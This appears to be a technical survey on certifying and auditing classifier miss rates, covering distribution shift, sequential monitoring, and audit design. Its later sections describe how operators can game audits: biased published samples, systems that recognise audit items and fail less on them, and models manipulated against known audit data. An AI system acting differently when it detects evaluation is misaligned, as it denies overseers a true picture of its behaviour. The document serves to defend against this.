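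They then applied the same thresholds to RAOS, a set of 163 clinical scans, and the average share missed exceeded the target for 7 of the 12 organs. It rose from 6.3% to 29.7% for the duodenum and from 6.4% to 14.3% for the right kidney. Of the five organs that stayed within the target, the two adrenal glands had a threshold of zero, which marks the entire scan as the organ. The other three, the bladder, liver and stomach, met the target with informative thresholds.

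Calibrating on 59 AMOS scans instead of about 236 made the transfer look better, with typically only two organs exceeding the target. A smaller sample requires a wider margin for sampling error, and that margin happened to offset part of the shift. An operator can't rely on this, because the margin depends on the sample size, not on how different the new site is.

Adhikary and colleagues could not find the cause. Many of the RAOS patients had undergone surgery to remove all or part of an organ, but the average miss rate was about the same for patients with and without such surgery, and the data did not include details of the scanners. An operator may therefore be unable to predict from a description of a new site whether a threshold will hold there.

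*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) reports a milder case. Its system selects parts of a segmented image for review, and the target was to leave at most 20% of the errors unselected. On a new image collection, the system missed 21.4% of errors near boundaries and 26.2% of the others. Recalibrating on labelled images from that collection brought both figures to about 19%.

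### Items that share a source

Near-copies of one spam message count as a single observation if the classifier catches or misses them all together. When misses are only partly correlated, a common approximation for the effective size of a sample of $n$ items, with $c$ items from each source, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(c-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between misses on two items from the same source. Suppose an operator labels 300 risky items, ten from each of 30 sources, and finds no misses. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 items count as about 55, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 5% instead of 1%. The sample can't reveal $\rho$, because with no misses there is no way to see whether misses cluster. The cautious choice is to count sources. Adhikary and colleagues do this with patients: each scan contains a huge number of voxels, but they treat it as one observation.

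The right sampling unit also depends on what the operator wants to promise. To promise that a threshold will work at new hospitals, the operator has to sample hospitals. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of them would meet the target takes 29 randomly chosen hospitals that all meet it. A million labelled items from one hospital would count as only one of those 29.

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested the effect of changing sources by simulating six groups of items that differed in how common errors were and how well the scores separated them. The aim was an error rate of at most 10% among accepted items, with at most a 10% chance of exceeding that target. With a rule based on the exact binomial bound, the error rate never exceeded the target in 100 runs when the calibration and test data both included all six groups, but it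 exceeded the target in 27 of 100 runs when they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three.

In a test on AI-generated images, the failures came from a few difficult generators. The data included fakes from seven generators, some of which were missing from the calibration sample. The system never exceeded its 20% limit when the test set included images from at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the limit in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three.

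### Groups hidden inside an average

An overall error rate can hide a group on which the system does much worse. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) calculates how easily an audit can overlook such a group. Suppose an AI system is allowed to fail on at most 5% of tasks. It fails on 15% of tasks from a group that makes up 1% of all tasks and on 2% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 2.1%. An audit of 400 random tasks certifies the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 almost always does. Certification is correct for the overall rate, but the smaller audit would include only about four tasks from the group, too few to certify the group even if none of them failed.

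If a group makes up a share $m$ of the population, a random sample must be about $1/m$ times as large as the sample needed from that group. In deVadoss's example, 312 tasks are enough to give a group with a 2% failure rate an 80% chance of passing. If that group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample must contain about 31,200 tasks to include 312 from the group.

The auditor can avoid most of this labelling if the group is recognisable beforehand, for example by the customer's country or the language of a post, because the auditor can then sample 312 tasks directly from the group. To measure a miss rate, however, the auditor also has to find the risky items within the group, and some groups are kinds of risk that the auditor can identify only by labelling. If 1% of items are risky and 1% of those are a rare kind of fraud, the auditor has to label about 590,000 random items to find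 59 examples.

### People who choose what to send

All the certificates so far assume that risky items arrive without regard to the classifier's mistakes, but someone who wants to get past the classifier will look for those mistakes. Suppose the certified miss rate is 1% and a spammer can see which messages get through. If each of 300 different messages has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The spammer can then send 10,000 copies of that message. If there are also 10,000 ordinary risky items, the overall miss rate rises from 1% to just over 50%.

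The original certificate was true of the risky items in its sample, but the spammer chooses which items to send next, so no fixed miss rate describes them. Adding the message that evaded the classifier to the calibration sample helps only until the spammer finds another that works.

A system can also change its own inputs without any attacker. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports one such case in a simulated power grid. Replacing the grid's control software with a version that minimised cost raised the share of single-line outages that would overload another line from 30% to 61%. A safety threshold calibrated under the old controller was therefore based on grid conditions that no longer held. deVadoss lists changes caused by the system itself among the problems that his proposed audit rules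 do not solve.

### Why unlabelled data can't reveal every change

Operators can monitor a classifier's scores without paying for labels, but the miss rate can change without any visible effect on those scores. If an unflagged kind of payment that used to be harmless becomes a common way to steal, its features and scores may stay exactly the same.

Other changes are visible in the scores but look like improvements. Suppose thieves in the running example learn to imitate ordinary payments, and 5,000 frauds that reviewers would have caught now pass. The review load falls from 50,000 items to 45,000, and reviewers find 4,500 frauds instead of 9,500. The miss rate has risen from 5% to 55%, but the operator might conclude that fraud has halved.

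Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a general version of this, using the same kind of argument that showed why labels from flagged items alone can't bound the missed mass. Two worlds can have the same scores and the same labels so far, even if every payment the system is now approving is legitimate in one world and fraudulent in the other. So no procedure can use that data alone to guarantee a low fraud rate among current approvals. Old labels help only if the operator assumes some link between past and present risk.

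*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a test that uses only the inputs to raise an alarm when errors seem to have become more common. Such a test has to infer errors from the inputs, so it can detect a shift towards items the classifier was already known to handle badly, but not a change in which items are risky if the inputs look the same.

### Correcting the old sample

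If the operator knows how the population has changed, they can still use the old labels by reweighting them, so that an item of a kind that is now twice as common counts twice. When only the frequency of risky items has changed, every risky item gets the same weight, so the measured miss rate does not change and reweighting corrects only quantities such as the missed mass. When the mix of inputs has changed, the weights vary from item to item, and reweighting relies on the assumption that items with the same features are as likely to be risky as before. Adhikary and colleagues chose not to make this assumption for CT scans.

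Reweighting can do badly when its assumption fails. Li and colleagues tried a method designed for changes in prevalence. It assumes that patients with the same outcome look the same in both groups. The method sent every patient to review when used with the clinical model, but with a model based on image features, it sent only 8% to review and released 84.5% of the patients who died.

An operator who doesn't know how the mix of groups will change can calculate a threshold for each known group and use the strictest. In Zhou and Wang's simulation, this reduced the share of runs that exceeded the 10% target from 27% to 1%. It also cut the share of items the system accepted from 62% to 2%, because each group had fewer labels and the hardest group determined the threshold. The method assumes that no new group is harder than the hardest one in the sample, and they state that it has no formal guarantee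 for unseen groups.

### Labelling at the new site

Recalibrating on fresh labels from the new population requires no assumption about how it differs from the old one. Adhikary and colleagues recalibrated their thresholds on RAOS scans, counting a threshold as usable if it met the target and at least half of the voxels it marked belonged to the organ. With 25 scans, six of the 12 organs had usable thresholds. The pancreas needed about 40 scans and the oesophagus about 80, while the other four organs had no usable threshold with up to 100 scans.

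The average rule needed only 10 to 15 scans for the first six organs. But at 25 scans, it missed more than 10% of an organ in up to 17.4% of patients, compared with at most 1.0% for the high-probability rule. Neither rule comes with a guarantee for individual patients. The recalibration and test scans came from the same site, so these numbers are probably optimistic for a hospital whose patients or scanners keep changing.

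### An allowance for the age of evidence

When labels arrive late, even a random sample describes the past. Deng handles this by adding a margin for possible change since then. Let $U$ be an upper bound on the fraud rate among audited payments below the threshold, $\bar a$ the average age of those audits, and $g$ the most that the rate could have risen per day. The system may approve payments automatically if

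$$U+g\,\bar a\le\alpha.$$

In one example, the limit on the fraud rate is 2%. The bank has 6,643 audits, which are 15.2 days old on average. Fraud was found in 85 of them, which gives an upper bound of 1.906% on the fraud rate. This is 0.094 percentage points below the limit, so the threshold passes only if the fraud rate rises by no more than about 0.006 points a day. A bank that expects faster change would need a stricter threshold or newer audits.

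The table shows the share of decisions that Deng's method automated on three public datasets as the allowance grew. The allowance is a percentage of the risk limit. It applies per day in the first dataset, per hour in the second and per time step in the third, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Allowed rise per period | Online purchases (days) | Card payments (hours) | Cryptocurrency transfers (time steps) |
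|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |

The guarantee depends on $g$, which the data may not be enough to set. When Deng tried to bound the rate of change from past audits, the typical bounds were 8 to 16 times the risk limit because there were too few audits in each period. In a separate stress test, an allowance of half the true change let an unsafe threshold pass up to 61% of the time, compared with about 4% when the allowance was correct. An allowance of 1.5 times the true change made false approvals very rare but also led to almost every safe threshold being rejected.

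More auditing can reduce or increase the total work. For online purchases, with labels arriving after three days, people had to read 27.0% of payments when the bank audited 5% of them, 23.2% when it audited 10% and 37.6% when it audited 30%. Audits take up reviewers' time, but the bank can't justify much automation without enough of them.

### A new audit in every window

If labels arrive quickly, the operator can recertify each batch before acting on it. Manoharan does this for power grids. Grid operators need to know whether the network would survive the loss of any one line, but fully simulating every such outage takes too long. A fast approximation scores the outages, and the operator skips the simulation for those that look safe. In each control window, Manoharan's method fully simulates a random sample of the outages, then uses fixed-order testing on this sample to decide which of the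 others the operator can skip.

The guarantee holds however much the grid has changed, because the population is the list of possible losses in the current window and the audit is a random sample of that list. A poor scoring model leads to more simulations but does not invalidate the bound. On a model of the European grid with a new controller and a limit of 15%, 67.1% of the losses skipped by a threshold calibrated on old data would have caused an overload. With a fresh audit, the figure was 1.1%, and the method ran 47% of the full simulations. On another grid with a different change of controller, it had to run 84%.

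Each window needs enough labels of its own. For a 15% limit at 90% confidence, the audit must include at least 15 losses from the skipped group, even if none of them causes an overload. If a window is too small, the method simulates everything.

A queue with human reviewers is harder to audit this way. Manoharan treats the full simulation as the truth and gets each answer in about 12 milliseconds, whereas a fraud label can take weeks. Risky items are also rarer, so certifying a 5% miss rate in the running example would take at least 5,900 random labels for every queue, on top of the 50,000 reviews. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes sampling some groups of items more heavily so that regular estimates need fewer labels, although this can loosen a guarantee when misses are rare. If each weekly certificate has a 5% failure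 probability, an operator could issue two or three false ones a year.

### Spot checks and a moving threshold

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, adjust the threshold continuously instead of certifying one. Reviewers read every item above the threshold and a random fraction $\gamma$ of those below it. When a spot check finds a risky item below the threshold, the threshold drops sharply. When reviewers find one above it, the threshold rises slightly. With scores between 0 and 1, step size $\eta$ and target $\alpha$, the two movements are

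$$\text{down by }\;\eta\,\frac{1-\gamma-\alpha}{\gamma},\qquad \text{up by }\;\eta\,\alpha.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 5% and $\eta$ is 0.01. A miss found by a spot check lowers the threshold by 0.18, and each risky item found above the threshold raises it by 0.0005. The drop is so large because each miss found represents about 20 misses, most of them undetected.

Over a stream with $n_T$ expected risky items, the expected number of misses divided by $n_T$ differs from $\alpha$ by at most

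$$\frac{1/\eta+1/\gamma}{n_T}.$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of items, including one chosen by an attacker who can see all past reviews. The proof's only source of randomness is the operator's choice of which items to spot-check, which the attacker can't know in advance.

In the running example, with 10,000 risky items, the bound is 1.2 percentage points, so the long-run miss rate would be between 3.8% and 6.2%. But spot-checking 5% of the unflagged pool would add about 47,500 reviews, nearly doubling the work. With only 100 risky items, the bound would be 120 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and offer a version that bounds the missed mass instead. Their tests on language-model answers used streams in which 21% to 30% were unsafe.

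The guarantee is also an average over the whole stream, so an attacker can get many items through before a spot check finds one. The method compensates by missing fewer items at other times. The guarantee also assumes that reviewers are always right, so any risky items they overlook add to the miss rate.

### Checking continuously

An operator who tests a fixed threshold every day at the 5% level will eventually get a false alarm even if nothing changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this for what it describes as the industry default, a test that repeatedly compares recent results with a baseline. On two datasets with no change, the test gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of streams.

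An e-process avoids this problem. It works like the wealth of a gambler who bets against a claim at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Suppose the claim is that the miss rate is at most 5%, and the operator labels a random sample of items as they arrive. The gambler starts with \$1 and, before each risky item, stakes 10% of their money on the classifier missing it. At a miss rate of 5%, fair odds return \$20 for every \$1 staked if the classifier misses. A miss multiplies the gambler's money by $0.9+0.1\times20=2.9$, and a catch multiplies it by 0.9.

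If three of the first ten risky items are misses, the gambler has $2.9^3\times0.9^7$, or about \$11.70. If the eleventh is also a miss, the gambler has about \$34.

As long as the claim is true, the gambler cannot make money on average, however they bet, so the chance that their money ever reaches \$20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check the total after every item and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches \$20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's entire life.

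The size of the bet determines which changes the operator can detect. In this example, if the miss rate rises to 15%, the money grows by about 7% per risky item, and an alarm takes about 43 risky items, which requires about 4,300 random labels at 1% prevalence. If the rate rises to 8%, the gambler usually loses money and may never raise the alarm, even though the claim is false. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) demonstrates the same failure with a bet sized for too large a change. Its remedy is to split the money among bets of different sizes.

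Past good performance can also delay an alarm. After 200 risky items with a 5% miss rate, the gambler would typically have less than a hundredth of a cent left. If the rate then rose to 15%, the alarm would take about 176 more risky items instead of 43. The operator can start new bets at regular intervals, but has to divide the 5% false-alarm probability among them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average error since monitoring began, which also reacts slowly to recent change. If 9,000 risky items had a 5% miss rate and the next 1,000 had 15%, the average would rise only to 6%.

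*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore harmless changes. A bet on misses does this, because new kinds of items affect the bet only if they change the classifier's miss rate. Monitors that compare new inputs with old ones would raise alarms for harmless changes too.

The miss rate can exceed its limit without triggering an alarm. In simulations by deVadoss, a system's failure rate rose from 2% to either 20% or 8%, with 1,000 tasks remaining. The monitor detected the rise to 20% in every run, after 55 tasks on average, but detected the rise to 8% in only 45% of runs.

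To renew a certificate, the operator has to bet the other way, that the classifier will catch each risky item. If the operator stakes everything each time, every catch multiplies the money by 1/0.95 and the first miss loses it all. Reaching \$20 then takes 59 catches in a row, the same number as the zero-miss formula. Staking half each time takes 116 catches, but a miss is then recoverable with about 27 more. Being able to stop at any time requires a larger sample, since a test planned in advance needs only 93 risky items if it allows one miss. Adhikary and colleagues used a bet of this kind, with stakes that adapt to the variation between patients, to recalibrate six organs with 25 scans, while the standard bound they compared it with needed 30 to 40.

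Betting can also test a proposed reweighting. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) fixes the new weights in advance and compares the predictions made with and without them on each incoming label. The gambler gains when the weighted prediction gave the actual label a higher probability than the unweighted one did. A large gain is evidence against the old predictions, but another correction might fit even better.

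All these monitors depend on the labels. If a language model supplies the labels and its provider updates the model, the measured miss rate can change even though the classifier has not. *Who Drifted* therefore runs a second e-process on a separate stream of anchor items to check the labeling model. In the paper's tests, this second e-process detected changes in the labeling model that a conventional method with a controlled false-alarm rate mostly missed.

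## What an outside auditor can establish

The operator can use the methods described so far to choose a setting, certify it and renew the certificate as the stream changes. An outside auditor can recompute the operator's certificate, test the setting in use on a fresh sample, or keep testing it over time, and each of these checks establishes something different.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can show | What it can't show |
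|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the certificate | The operator's labelled sample and formula | Wrong arithmetic, a missing correction, or an average guarantee presented as a stronger one | Discarded attempts, a hand-picked sample or wrong labels |
| Test the setting in use | A fresh random sample that includes unflagged items, with independent labels | Whether the miss rate is within the limit now | Whether it will stay there |
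| Keep testing | A steady supply of fresh labels | That the miss rate has risen | Small or brief rises |

### Recomputing the operator's certificate

The auditor can recompute a certificate from the operator's calibration sample by counting the misses at the chosen threshold and applying the formula. This requires no new labels. It catches an operator who reported the observed miss rate as if it were a bound, or who forgot to correct for trying several candidates.

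It can't reveal attempts that the operator left out. Suppose an operator has 20 settings whose true miss rates are exactly 5%. The operator tests each one on its own sample, with a failure probability of 5%, and submits only a setting that passes. The chance that at least one passes is up to

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%.$$

The submitted file might show 59 risky items and no misses, the same as an honest operator would submit after a single test. An auditor who knew about all 20 tests would have divided the failure probability by 20 and required 117 risky items with no misses.

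Testing many settings and discarding the failures mainly helps to get a pass when the settings' true miss rates are only slightly too high. A setting with a true miss rate of 10% has a 0.2% chance of passing the 59-item test, so testing 20 such settings gives only about a 4% chance of at least one pass.

The operator could register every test before labelling starts, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the register was complete. Testing on a fresh sample avoids this problem, because the number of settings the operator discarded doesn't affect how many new items the chosen one misses. This works only if the operator fixes the setting before the auditor draws the sample and can't secretly repeat the test.

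The order matters because an operator who knows the test items can prepare for them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied schemes that certify a model while keeping it secret. The schemes use cryptography to prove that the model in use is the one the auditor tested and that the test calculation was correct. The researchers left those proofs intact and used their knowledge of the audit data to manipulate the training data. One resulting model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not expose the manipulation. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. They conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data, or reuses test data that the operator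 has largely learned from an earlier audit.

### Samples that the operator picks

An operator may offer the auditor a set of labelled decisions as evidence. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed how an operator could choose such a set dishonestly and avoid detection. They studied fairness, measured by the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

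Their method first sets how many records to publish from each combination of group and decision, so that the published gap is small. It then picks the records that keep the published features as close as possible to those of the full data. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the records to turn one data set into the other.

Fukuchi and colleagues simulated a lender that had made 1,000 decisions, with approval rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the groups. The lender published 200 of the decisions, in which the gap was under 10 points. A detector who knew that income was the only feature that mattered compared the incomes in the published set with those of 200 independent applicants. The comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the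 published set had the approval rate that best avoided detection, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest sample. Fukuchi and colleagues also faked fairness on real records, including risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida.

They did not test miss rates, but the same trick should work. An operator with 1,000 labelled risky items, 100 of them missed, could publish a few hundred with hardly any misses. It could replace each omitted miss with a caught item that had similar features and scored just above the threshold. Misses that scored far below the threshold would be harder to replace, because omitting them would leave a visible gap in the features.

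Fukuchi and colleagues argue that if a detector who knows the true distribution can't spot the bias, no realistic detector can. But their theorem covers only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and another test might detect bias that this one misses. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) recommends combining several tests and requiring large samples, which leave less room for undetectable changes. Some carefully constructed samples still passed its combined tests, and the paper warns that an operator who knows which tests the authority uses can pass them more easily.

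The detector in these experiments had its own sample of applicants but no access to the decisions the lender would make about them. An auditor who can independently choose items, run them through the classifier and label them doesn't need the operator's sample.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the auditor draws 59 fresh risky items, and the limit on the miss rate is 5%. If the operator has to prove compliance at 95% confidence, the system passes only if it misses none of them. A system with a true miss rate of 2% passes about 30% of the time ($0.98^{59}$).

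If the auditor has to prove a breach instead, they need at least seven misses to keep the chance of a false accusation below 5%. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would produce six or more misses in 7.4% of samples and seven or more in 2.7%. A system with a true miss rate of 10%, twice the limit, would produce six or fewer misses 62% of the time, and in those cases the auditor could not prove the breach.

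| True miss rate | No misses: compliance proved | One to six misses: neither proved | Seven or more: breach proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 45% | Practically never |
| 2% | 30% | 70% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 92.4% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 62% | 38% |
| 20% | Practically never | 3.5% | 96.5% |

For most of these systems, neither side usually proves its case, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A small audit that finds no breach is therefore weak evidence that the guarantee holds.

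A larger sample can serve both sides. Let $\alpha$ be the limit, $q$ the miss rate of a good system that ought to pass, $\delta$ the chance of passing a system at the limit, and $\beta$ the chance of failing the good one. The cut-off for passing has to lie far enough below $\alpha$ and far enough above $q$ to allow for sampling error in each case:

$$\alpha-z_\delta\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}=q+z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

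where $z$ is the number of standard errors that corresponds to each chance (1.645 for 5%). Solving for the number of risky items gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{z_\delta\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}+z_\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{\alpha-q}\right)^2.$$

With a miss-rate limit of 5%, a good system that misses 2% of risky items, and both error probabilities set at 5%, the formula gives a sample of 385 risky items. The exact binomial calculation gives 386, with up to 12 misses allowed. An auditor who has to prove a breach can use the same sample.

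| Risky items | Random items to label, at 1% prevalence | Misses that prove compliance | Misses that prove a breach | Chance that a 2% system proves compliance | Chance that the auditor proves a 10% system in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | about 5,900 | 0 | 7 or more | 30% | 38% |
| 234 | about 23,400 | 6 or fewer | 18 or more | 81% | 90% |
| 386 | about 38,600 | 12 or fewer | 28 or more | 95% | 97% |

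The required sample grows quickly as the good system's true miss rate approaches the limit. At 4%, the formula gives about 4,600 risky items, and finding that many takes about 460,000 random labels. An operator who expects to pass an affordable audit therefore needs a miss rate well below the limit.

### When the operator declares the mix of cases

These calculations assume that the auditor's sample represents the live stream. deVadoss proposes audit rules for cases where the operator may try to make the sample unrepresentative. Under these rules, the operator declares what mix of cases the system handles, and the auditor samples cases in those proportions.

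Suppose 60% of the risky items are spam and 40% are fraud, and the classifier misses 2% of the spam and 12% of the fraud. The true miss rate is 6%. If the operator declares a mix of 80% spam and 20% fraud, the audited miss rate falls to 4%, below a 5% limit. Declaring only spam would lower it to 2%.

deVadoss proposes to compare the declared mix with the live traffic and charge the operator for the difference. If $\hat p_j$ is the declared share of case type $j$ and $p_j$ the true share, a false declaration costs on average

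$$\lambda\sum_j(\hat p_j-p_j)^2$$

more than an honest one, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is ten times what the certificate is worth to the operator. Declaring 80% spam instead of 60% then costs 80% of the certificate's value. Declaring 65% costs only 5% of it, and lowers the audited miss rate by half a percentage point.

A small lie therefore stays cheap. The benefit of a false declaration grows roughly in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows with the square, so a sufficiently small lie generally pays whatever the penalty. deVadoss shows that the penalty still limits how much the lie can hide. With $C$ types of case and a certificate worth $V$, the true failure rate exceeds the declared one by at most

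$$\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{2}\sqrt{\frac{CV}{\lambda}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest failure rates of any type.

This bound is loose, and in the example it allows the operator to hide 2.2 percentage points. The penalty worked much better in deVadoss's simulation of 500 operators, each with eight types of case. Of the operators, 421 had true failure rates above the limit. When these 421 declared honestly, they obtained a certificate 0.2% of the time. With no penalty, the most profitable declarations raised this to 45.7%, and a penalty of ten times the certificate's value brought it back to 0.2%.

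The penalty works only if the authority can observe the true mix. An app store or cloud provider can often see which countries or languages the traffic comes from. But a miss rate depends on the mix of *risky* items, which nobody knows without labels. An auditor who can sample the live stream at random doesn't have to rely on a declared mix, though it is still useful for deciding when the traffic has changed so much that the certificate should lapse.

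### When the system recognises the audit

Even a representative sample misleads if the operator handles it differently from ordinary traffic. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about the Meta Ad Library, which regulators and researchers can search for fraudulent advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, so the regulators saw fewer fraudulent advertisements than they otherwise would have.

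deVadoss models this with two numbers. The system recognises each audit item with probability $d$, and fails on recognised items a fraction $\varepsilon$ less often than usual. If its true failure rate is $p$, the auditor measures

$$p(1-d\varepsilon).$$

He assumes that a system fails 60% less often on items it recognises as part of the audit. A system with a true failure rate of 6% would therefore appear to have a rate of 2.4% if it recognised every audit item. His simulated audit sets a 5% limit on the failure rate, runs 400 trials, and certifies a system that fails at most 11 of them. None of the systems in the table should be certified.

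| True failure rate | Falsely certified, no recognition | Falsely certified, half the items recognised | Falsely certified, all items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 12.2% |

His remedy is a sealed sample of live traffic, which brings the false certification rate back to the figures in the "no recognition" column.

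1. Before the audit period starts, the auditor secretly draws random positions in the coming stream, such as 40,000 of the next million items.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. Nobody can read the list from it, but the auditor can't change the list afterwards.
3. The operator handles all the traffic as usual.
4. Afterwards, labellers judge the items on the list, and the auditor reveals the list along with the results.

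The system can't treat the audited items differently because none of its inputs depend on which items are on the list. The commitment also protects the operator, since an auditor can't look for misses and then claim to have drawn them at random. If 1% of items are risky, 40,000 positions would include about 400 risky items. The operator also has to hand over its record of decisions before seeing the list. Otherwise, it could correct the record to match.

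deVadoss would use the same sample to grade whoever certified the system. A certifier who stated a failure rate of $\hat r$ gets an expected penalty of $p(1-p)+(\hat r-p)^2$, which is smallest when $\hat r$ equals the live rate $p$. Grading certifiers on audit items that the system recognises would instead reward those who repeated the flattering rate.

These calculations use assumed numbers, including the 60% reduction, which deVadoss chose. He does not evaluate a real system. A system that recognised the audit and made no errors during it would almost always get a certificate, whatever its failure rate in deployment.

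If live sampling is impossible, the auditor may be able to catch an operator who alters its answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a few alterations can be enough. In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, changing two decisions hides a one-point gap in approval rates. They suggest including some items, called canaries, whose true results the auditor already knows. If the operator alters $m$ of $n$ answers and the auditor has $k$ canaries, each with a chance $u$ of going unrecognised, the auditor catches the operator with probability

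$$1-\left(1-\frac{um}{n}\right)^k.$$

With two altered answers in 400 and 20 unrecognisable canaries, this is only 9.5%.

Canaries should work better for miss rates, because a dishonest operator alters only the answers that show misses. Suppose a system misses 40 of 400 risky audit items and the audit allows at most 11 misses. The operator then has to change 29 of the 40 misses to catches. Suppose also that the auditor has already sent some of the same items through the public service from an ordinary account and seen the system miss five of them. If the operator picks the 29 at random, the chance that it leaves all five unaltered is under 0.1%.

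Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding the audit items in a larger set. The operator must answer every item, and the auditor retrieves the answers to a secret subset without revealing which ones. The operator then has to alter many more answers to be confident of passing. But it still knows that the larger set is for an audit, and could have careful reviewers check all of it. A sealed sample of live traffic prevents this, unless the operator is willing to give all its traffic the same care.

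### Repeated certification and monitoring

An operator who updates its classifier every month needs a new certificate each time, and every attempt is another chance to pass wrongly. deVadoss compares three ways of handling this over 24 attempts. The simplest allows a 5% chance of passing wrongly on every attempt. Another allows 2.5% on the first attempt and halves it on each later one, so the total chance of passing wrongly never exceeds 5%.

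The third, known as alpha-investing, gives the operator a budget of failure probability. Each test uses some of the budget, and each pass adds some back. This limits the expected number of false certificates to 5% of the sum of 0.95 and the expected total number of certificates, but it doesn't cap the chance of ever issuing a false one.

In the simulation, 70% of the attempts involved a good system with a 2% failure rate, and the rest involved a system exactly at the 5% limit. Each audit had 400 trials.

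| Failure probability | Good systems certified | Sequences of 24 with at least one false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 94% | 23% |
| Halved each time | 21% | 1% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

Halving protects the public but soon makes certification almost impossible. By the fifteenth attempt, a system must have at most two failures in 400 trials to pass, and a good system has about a 1% chance of doing so.

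deVadoss favours alpha-investing over a fixed 5%, which he says guarantees nothing across attempts. In his own simulation, though, the fixed 5% certified slightly more good systems and issued fewer false certificates. The reason is that most of the attempts were good, so alpha-investing kept earning budget and could afford laxer tests. Its guarantee matters more when most attempts are bad. If all 24 systems were exactly at the limit, using 5% every time would give a 58% chance of at least one false certificate, and every certificate issued would be false.

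An operator could also escape an error budget by dividing one service into several and claiming a new budget for each. deVadoss therefore suggests that a regulator set one budget for the whole firm and let the firm divide it among its systems. The regulator then has to know which systems belong to the same firm and, as with every budget rule, has to see all the attempts.

Between certifications, the auditor also has to confirm that the operator hasn't changed the setting. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. In deVadoss's scheme, a certificate covers one exact configuration until an expiry date, and any change voids it. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the configuration, and he recommends that the hosting platform, not the operator, check that the configuration in use still matches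 it.

An auditor who tracks only misses over time can see an improvement even when total cost has risen. In deVadoss's monitoring simulation, when the failure rate rose to 20%, switching to a human fallback after the alarm reduced total failures from about 220 to 41. But the switch increased total cost if each task handled by the fallback cost more than 0.19 times as much as a failure. For a review queue, the auditor should therefore record the review load along with the miss rate.

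### Letting the operator do most of the labelling

Labels are the main expense in all of these audits, so computer scientists have asked whether the auditor could get most of them from the operator without having to trust it. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues studied this question with a "prover" who has trained a model and a "verifier" with fewer resources. The prover may lie, and the verifier must reject false claims with high probability.

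Checking a stated error rate on a random sample takes no more labels for a complicated model than for a simple one. Goldwasser and colleagues focus on a harder claim, that no other model in the same family would do much better. An operator might make this claim to justify a high miss rate. An auditor can't check it by testing the operator's model alone, because the claim is also about the other models in the family.

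For some families of classifiers, the prover can give a short proof that every member has at least a certain error rate. Suppose each classifier in the family flags items that score at or above some threshold. Suppose also that 3% of all items are risky and score below 0.2, and another 3% are safe and score above 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 or more misses all the low-scoring risky items, and a threshold below 0.2 wrongly flags all the high-scoring safe ones, so every threshold has an error rate of at least 3%. The verifier needs only a modest sample to check the two percentages.

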